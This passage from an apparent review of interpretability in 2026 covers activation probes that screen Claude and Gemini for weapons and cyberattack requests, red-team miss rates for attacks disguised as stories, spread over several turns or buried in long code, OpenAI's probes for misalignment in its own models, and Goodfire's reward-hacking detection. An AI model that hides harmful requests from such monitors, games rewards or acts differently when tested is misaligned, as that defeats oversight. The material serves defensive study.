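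How long simple methods will keep working is also a question of fact, and the evidence so far is mixed. Models' written reasoning became a less reliable guide during 2026, as Gao's argument would suggest, but steering against test recognition still had an effect on Claude Mythos Preview.

Nobody seems to know how interpretability researchers now divide their time. The DeepMind team believes that too many of them follow their curiosity, but finds it hard to tell whether too many are attempting complete reverse-engineering. All sides want a mixture of approaches, but without a count of how many researchers are pursuing each, they cannot say which one the next researcher should take up.

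AI timelines mainly affect *q*. The ten years of effort that Gao's supporter had in mind would end around December 2035, which is also the longest the DeepMind team wants to wait. The supporter and the team disagree about the years before then. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should give a ten-year project little credit unless AI labour can greatly shorten it, while someone who expects AGI in 2040 can give it nearly full credit. Timelines do not explain the whole disagreement, since the DeepMind team would still insist on regular checks if it had 20 years.

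The value *V* depends on what people want from the research. Gao and the DeepMind team both want safe AGI, so new evidence about *p* and *q* could lead them to agree. Some of the people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed rejected judging interpretability by its usefulness, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." A late answer to Bau's scientific questions also loses little of its value. An explanation of what a belief is inside a model would presumably interest him as much in 2040 as in 2028.

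## Companies that use or sell interpretability

The researchers in that dispute valued interpretability for safety or science. A company also has to consider whether it saves or earns money, which was unclear in 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 19 (24%) as mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category after work on human feedback (39%). Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic.

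Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies gained from each kind of research. Work on human feedback obviously benefited them because it made chatbots more helpful. Interpretability might impress engineers a company wanted to hire, but few customers would notice it. It might help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions, though progress in interpretability might also bring such rules sooner. They judged the economic benefits to be indirect. A company that understands its models may find them easier to improve, but nobody could predict which improvements would follow.

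One benefit of interpretability has since become direct, because companies can screen conversations for dangerous requests much more cheaply by using activations that their models have already computed. This screening arguably belongs under what Delaney and colleagues called robustness, which includes protection against attacks. They did expect robustness to be key to selling AI.

### Why probes are cheap

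A company can have a second language model read every conversation, but that model has to process the whole text itself. A probe uses activations that the main model has already computed. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the arithmetic for one word fragment. Their example is a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, and it needs one multiplication and one addition for each number. A small separate classifier needs about the same for each of its 4 billion weights:

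$$2\times 46\times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 2\times 4\text{ billion} = 8\text{ billion}.$$

The classifier therefore does about 21,000 times as much arithmetic.

In practice, a probe can still slow a model down. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a more elaborate probe to Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI, and held back each word until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five chips instead of four.

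### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic uses a probe as the first of two filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. If the score is above a set limit, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

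Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored conversations without interfering in them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which it would have stopped in a full deployment.

The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of filters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an early version of those filters added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the previous generation also added 23%, a company that spent $100 million running a model would have paid $23 million for the old filters and would pay about $0.8 million for the new ones.

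Most of this saving came from changes other than the probe. Anthropic had already built a two-stage system with ordinary classifiers at both stages, which used 27.8% as much computing as the old filters, or $6.4 million in this example. The probe therefore accounts for about $5.6 million of the $22.2 million saved. That is still a direct economic benefit, measured against the best alternative.

It is less clear whether the probe made the filters harder to beat. People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found one or two. The new system also flagged slightly more real traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. But on a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than two ordinary classifiers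 together. The probe's scores matched the classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' scores matched each other. This supports Nanda's hope that internal methods fail for different reasons than external ones.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their experiments informed the probes now running for real users. They say a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The table compares their preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written instructions for spotting attacks.

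| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks placed in very long code | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

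Neither is always better, and both miss many disguised attacks. Sending only the uncertain cases to Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything and produced fewer errors, although the margins of error overlap.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. If a harmful request of 50 fragments that each score +10 is placed among 950 fragments of code that each score −1, the average score is −0.45, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt does not flag the request. In the tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks placed in long code. A probe that uses the highest scores tends to flag harmless prompts instead, because a long text offers more chances for an accidental high score. One such version flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The preferred probe averages over ten fragments at a time and uses the highest of these averages. A developer who tested only on short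 prompts would have discovered the problem only after release.

The comparison between Reflection AI's probe and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, depends heavily on the measure. The probe found 93.1% of harmful passages, and Kimi K3 found 72.7%. But when the task was only to flag conversations that contained something harmful, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. On 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe raised false alarms in about 18 and Kimi K3 in one. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on more than a million passages labeled by the same automatic procedure as the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

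OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own models' behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system in which probes form the lowest of four layers, below an AI reviewer and two kinds of automated investigation. This monitoring is closer to the aim of Anthropic's pre-release audits than misuse detection is, but it happens while the models are in use.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a summary of that January's research, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that use a probe as the first filter. Kramár and colleagues trace the simplest probes to a 2016 paper, so the method took about nine years to reach routine use in these products. For most of that time, no chatbot was capable of helping with a serious attack. Once companies needed such filters, progress was quick. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective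 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that a probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. Google DeepMind published good results with probes in March 2025, about ten months before it described probes in Gemini.

### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

When a filter wrongly stops a chemistry student's conversation, the probe's scores may show where in the conversation the problem began, but not what the model represented at that point or why the score was high. Someone who defines interpretability as explaining a model's behaviour could reasonably call the probe an ordinary classifier that takes activations as input.

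Companies have also made probes more accurate but harder to understand. The simplest probe is a single direction, which a researcher can inspect or add to the activations to see what changes. Reflection AI's probe is a small neural network with about 350,000 parameters and a memory of earlier text. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, produced one of the best probe designs in Google DeepMind's tests.

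There are also reasons to count probes as interpretability. A probe works only because models represent concepts such as harmful intent in a form that a simple classifier can read, which interpretability researchers helped establish. Google DeepMind counts using model internals as part of its interpretability work even when the purpose isn't explanation. Probes also meet Orgad and colleagues' standard for actionable work, since companies use them to decide which conversations to stop.

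It seems fair to credit interpretability research with probes, but their success should not be counted as progress towards explaining models. A company can use a probe for years without learning how its model plans or why it lies. How quickly companies adopted probes is therefore weak evidence about when Amodei's MRI will arrive.

### Goodfire

Interpretability is a small part of Anthropic's and Google's businesses, but Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in June 2024, depends on it. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists investments of $7 million in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investment firm B Capital led the round, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names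 Salesforce and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the other investors.

In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times the startup's February valuation. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were trying to work out why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

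These figures show what investors and a possible buyer thought Goodfire might eventually be worth, not its revenue. It is unclear how much customers pay the company. Some of the money is for research, according to the press release in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026).

By September 2026, Goodfire's website offered a product called Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, and had a pricing page. This shows that Goodfire is trying to sell Silico, but not that customers have come to rely on it.

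The best evidence of a customer using interpretability concerns Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a February 2026 podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, describes a system that Rakuten runs in production. It checks customers' messages for personal data, fragment by fragment, so that Rakuten does not pass private details to outside providers. The system had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, but Goodfire had to train it on artificial examples because it could not use real customers' personal data.

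If Goodfire's account of its own work is accurate, that work was in a customer's live product at most 20 months after the company was founded. Goodfire also says in the same notes that sparse autoencoders sometimes do worse than classifiers trained directly on activations at detecting personal data, hallucinations or harmful intent. A company that sells interpretability has a strong reason to want the more explanatory tool to perform better, so this admission is good support for Google DeepMind's results.

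Goodfire has also published research. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) and describes probes that detect it. The same month Ai2, a nonprofit that releases its training data along with its models, described a project in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested ways to correct it. Ai2 says the fixes preserved the wider gains from training. The project depended on access to the training data, which most other downloadable models do not come with.

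Correcting the data avoids the danger that Amodei saw in training a model directly on a scan's results. Longterm Wiki reports that Goodfire has begun to use interpretability during training, which the company calls intentional design, and that this has started a debate among safety researchers about whether interpretability can then still serve as an independent check. Other companies may face the same choice. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate whether their probe's scores could help to train models. Companies have a commercial reason to take this risk, because a customer will probably pay more to have a fault removed than to be told about it.

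Goodfire's scientific results are at an earlier stage. In 2025 it worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and found features that matched known structures, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. This was a good check on the method, but biologists learned little new from it. In January 2026 Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood relied heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments, which they presented as a new kind of marker. If this holds up, researchers will have learned something about a disease by studying an AI model. Before doctors could use the marker, researchers would have to show in many more patients that it improves on existing blood tests.

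Goodfire's least proven work may be part of its appeal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher. In a post, Cammarata argued that researchers have misread networks that look too tangled to understand. For example, one neuron in an old image-recognition model responds to both cats and cars. Earlier researchers thought the neuron represented unrelated concepts, but Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

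If many neurons turned out to be like this, the superposition problem would be smaller than most researchers believe. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes some enthusiastic reactions, but also reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Reinterpreting a single neuron in an image model is basic research, regardless of how much Goodfire might sell for.

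On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but said the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give such evaluators the same access as employees.

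Goodfire's independence deserves some scrutiny. OpenAI explored buying it only months before appointing it, and The Information describes it as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI's rules for assessors require disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help. But few companies have these skills, so such conflicts will be hard to avoid.

### Anthropic's plan to sell explanations

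In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He gave the example of mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

Twenty months later, Anthropic is not publicly known to sell anything of this kind. It has benefited commercially from studying activations through cheaper filters, but customers never see these filters, and they don't explain any decisions.

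The likely obstacle is that an explanation given to a customer must be true of that customer's case. A bank might tell an applicant that the model refused the loan because of a low income. If the model would have refused the same applicant at twice the income, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded convincing. A useful explanation implies a prediction about what would have changed the model's answer. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, white-box tools gave agents no advantage in making such predictions.

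The bank also has a cheap alternative, which is to change the income on the form, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. To be worth paying for, a white-box explanation would have to identify factors that nobody thought to vary, such as a phrase in the application that the model associates with a particular ethnic group. A probe for that association might be a better first product than a general explanation, because the bank would know what it was looking for.

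### Which uses are still pre-commercial

The uses companies have found or hoped for now span all four stages. The stage is less certain when the only evidence comes from the seller.

| Use | Stage in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse probes in Claude and Gemini | 4, routine use | The companies' papers on systems for live products |
| OpenAI's probes on its own agents | 4, routine use | OpenAI's description of its current system |
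| Personal-data detection at Rakuten | 4, if Goodfire's account is right | Podcast notes |
| Silico | On sale, but customers' reliance on it is unclear | Goodfire's website |
| Goodfire's assessments of OpenAI's models | 3, trial in real conditions | A pilot that began in November |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | Between 2 and 3 | Recorded conversations and tests on a working server |
| Tracing faults to training data | 2, test on a practical task | The project with Ai2's models |
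| Markers of disease | Between 1 and 2 | Early results |
| Explanations of decisions for customers | Between 1 and 2 | Research tools, but no known product |

Reflection AI's probe can be called pre-commercial. It has a definite use and has run under realistic conditions, but the evidence so far is from tests. The term also fits Goodfire's assessments at OpenAI and, more loosely, its tracing of faults to training data, which model developers may soon pay for.

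Companies already rely on misuse probes. Silico is on sale, but that doesn't show that it works well. Explanations of individual decisions have a known use, and some customers would probably pay for them, but white-box tools don't yet work better than simply changing the application and running the model again.

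## Government funding and rules for interpretability

Companies pay for interpretability when it makes a product cheaper to run or safer to sell. A government that wants interpretability for other uses has to fund it, buy it or require it. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (a Washington policy organisation), proposes funding and buying it.

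### Research money, joint agreements and purchasing

The memo bases its case for hurrying on two forecasts. Some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027, while AI companies thought that reliably understanding a model's internals could take 5 to 10 years. The second forecast is Amodei's, and the memo cites no other company for it. If powerful systems come first, officials will have to deploy them without understanding them, or hold back and risk falling behind other countries.

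More money helps only if it speeds up the research a lot. Suppose the tools would be ready in April 2030, Amodei's earliest date, without new money, and that new money makes all the remaining work go 50% faster from October 2026, the start of the US government's 2027 budget year. The last three and a half years of work would then take 28 months. The tools would be ready in February 2029, which is 14 months sooner but still more than a year after the end of 2027.

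The memo also argues that interpretability would help the government use the AI it already has. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. According to the memo, interpretability could make it easier to update a model's outdated facts, remove secrets it has memorised and block jailbreaks. At present, updating facts and removing secrets tend to make the model worse at other things.

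The memo first proposes federal research funding, which mainly suits stage one, basic research. The White House would name interpretability a strategic priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which sets research aims for the next three to five years. The budget office would then tell agencies to plan around it, and the agencies would have to ask Congress for money before they could award grants. The memo also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone makes one that meets a set standard. These would fund later stages, because a company would earn nothing from them until it had a working tool.

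Joint research agreements between agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would suit stages two and three. Government experts know which failures would matter most in intelligence or military work, so they could attack a system to find its weaknesses. Interpretability researchers would then look for the causes of those weaknesses and try to fix them.

A government preference for buying interpretable AI could give sellers a reason to maintain interpretability tools, helping the tools move from trials into routine use. The memo suggests counting the risk of not understanding a system as part of its cost. Suppose system A costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a failure that would cost $40 million, so its expected total cost is $12 million. System B costs $10.5 million but comes with tools for examining its internals. The agency should buy B if the tools cut the chance of failure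 to 2%, which would bring B's expected total to $11.3 million, but should buy A if the tools make no difference, since B's total would then be $12.5 million.

The choice depends entirely on how much the tools reduce failures, and in *AuditBench* the average white-box tool hardly improved an agent's chance of finding a planted flaw. According to the memo, ranking systems by interpretability is difficult today, but the funded research and joint agreements should make it easier. The memo describes the purchasing preference as an interim measure, though, so agencies would have to apply it before they had a good ranking.

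### Whether companies neglect the research

The economic argument for public funding is that a company keeps only part of the benefit of its research. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to everyone who builds or uses AI, but the company that pays for it gains only $5 million because its rivals can read the results. The company will not pay for the study, although it is worth five times its cost. The national research plan exists partly for such cases, and favours risky research that industry may neglect because it brings no immediate commercial return.

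Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Vought, his budget director, make a similar argument in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), their instructions to agencies for the 2028 budget. They think the government has an advantage over industry in work with distant, widely shared benefits, and they want foundational research to get a larger share of the money.

Interpretability as a whole is not neglected in this sense, because the leading companies publish a lot on it and investors have put a lot of money into Goodfire. It is harder to establish how much the AI companies themselves spend. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in startups, but gave no amounts.

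The argument is stronger for some parts of the field than for others, and it has become stronger since the memo. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted from seeking complete explanations to work with nearer-term uses. A company also has little reason to build tools for people who cannot see its model's weights. Public money would probably add most in areas like these and least for misuse probes, which already save companies money.

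### From the AI Action Plan to the first projects

In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new national research plan. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the White House wanted this plan to prioritize "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, among other things. In September, a White House budget memo (2025) named interpretability as an area of emphasis for fundamental AI research in 2027. The Federation had asked for this, though it is unclear whether the Federation's memo had any influence.

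The research plan seems not to have appeared by early December 2026. In August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that an AI plan was still due from the White House science office, which may be this one.

The Action Plan also called for a programme led by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The resulting programme, AI Forge, is to pay university teams to work on interpretability, keeping AI under control and making it resistant to attack.

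| Date | Step | Months since the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Action Plan calls for the programme | 0 |
| January 2026 | Eight AI companies and more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discuss the research challenges | 6 |
| June 2026 | DARPA publishes the challenges and asks universities what they can do | 11 |
| Late 2027 at the earliest | The first 12-month projects end, if they start around the end of 2026 | 29 |

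DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists five interpretability challenges. One is to develop causal methods that let operators predict how a model will behave under stress. Another is to find out, without access to an AI system's internals, why it failed after a long series of steps. A third is to trace how an agent forms goals, plans and uses tools. These are sensible choices because current circuit tracing works poorly on long reasoning and on agents. AI Forge's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round. The two on interpretability are to predict failures and to establish what caused them.

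DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year (*AI Forge Program*, 2026). The AI Forge forum, which handles applications, lists a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first round. The $150 million that Goodfire raised in February 2026 would pay for 100 projects of that size.

The limit does not include computing, which teams request separately. This should help universities that cannot afford large experiments. But credits for a company's model usually give access to its outputs but not its activations, so teams may still have to do white-box research on open models.

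DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. The forum's website has listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and there is no public sign yet that DARPA has chosen any winners.

The length of the projects fits poorly with DARPA's reason for funding them, which is that companies underfund these challenges because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. A team with 12 months has to produce results about as fast as a company would demand, and training a doctoral student takes several years. AI Forge therefore suits stages two and three better than basic research. DARPA seems to intend this, since it wants "operational interpretability" and hopes companies will invest once the early risks are smaller. The slow research that companies have been dropping still needs another source of money.

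Ordinary NSF grants are one possible source of funding, but they may shrink. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the president again proposed cutting the budgets of the NSF and the standards institute that houses CAISI, although Congress had recently supported research spending. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

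In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from public and private partners. It supports many kinds of alignment research, so interpretability receives only part of the money.

Joint agreements and purchasing have made less visible progress. Breaking Defense reports that the Action Plan calls for agencies to organise AI hackathons with outside experts. These might reveal weaknesses but are too short for the research needed to explain them. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to simplify cooperative research agreements, which would help every field that uses them.

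The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations. By late August 2026, agencies had new ways to buy AI, and CAISI had published several evaluations of models, but the public record did not show whether agencies used those evaluations when buying. If agencies don't yet use ordinary test results, they are probably not close to preferring interpretable systems.

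### Writing rules before the tools exist

In April 2025 Amodei thought it was too early for a law making companies examine their models' internals, because it was unclear what the law should require. He preferred to make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and everyone could see which of them behaved more responsibly.

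The history of sparse autoencoders supports his caution. A law written in 2024 might well have required companies to search new models with them, only months before simpler methods beat them in practical tests. A law could instead require a result, such as finding eight of ten planted flaws, but a tool that passes may be little help with flaws nobody planted. A company that must pass a scan before it can sell a model also has a strong reason to train the model to pass, which Amodei warned against.

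The opposing argument is that requirements create demand. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a policymaker's compliance requirements may push developers to fix problems, but they give no example. One example from another industry is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% before they had the technology to do it. The government later postponed the full limits, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

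Interpretability has no measurement that people trust as much as inspectors' measurements of exhaust emissions, so a strict requirement might mainly create demand for reassuring reports. The memo suggests that the US standards institute could start developing metrics, with the caveat that this may be premature. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, might seem a natural place for the work, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence.

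Laws that require explanations already exist, but they have done little for interpretability so far. Amodei's mortgage example suggests that such a requirement can lead companies to avoid a technology instead of learning to explain it.

The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty to explain decisions. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing a loan. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

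Neither article requires anyone to identify features or circuits. A bank might comply by explaining that the model's score decided the case and that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It could check that explanation without white-box tools. The Act therefore creates demand for accurate explanations of decisions, but not necessarily for interpretability.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set both duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The right to an explanation covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so a delay would probably postpone it too.

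California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but does not require them to look inside their models. The federal government's framework for testing leading models is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered models' internals.

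A company can disclose a great deal without showing how much its interpretability methods add, as Anthropic has done in its system cards. A disclosure rule could require each company to report how many problems it found only by looking inside a model, and what it changed as a result. Companies could comply before the tools are mature, because they would be allowed to report zero.
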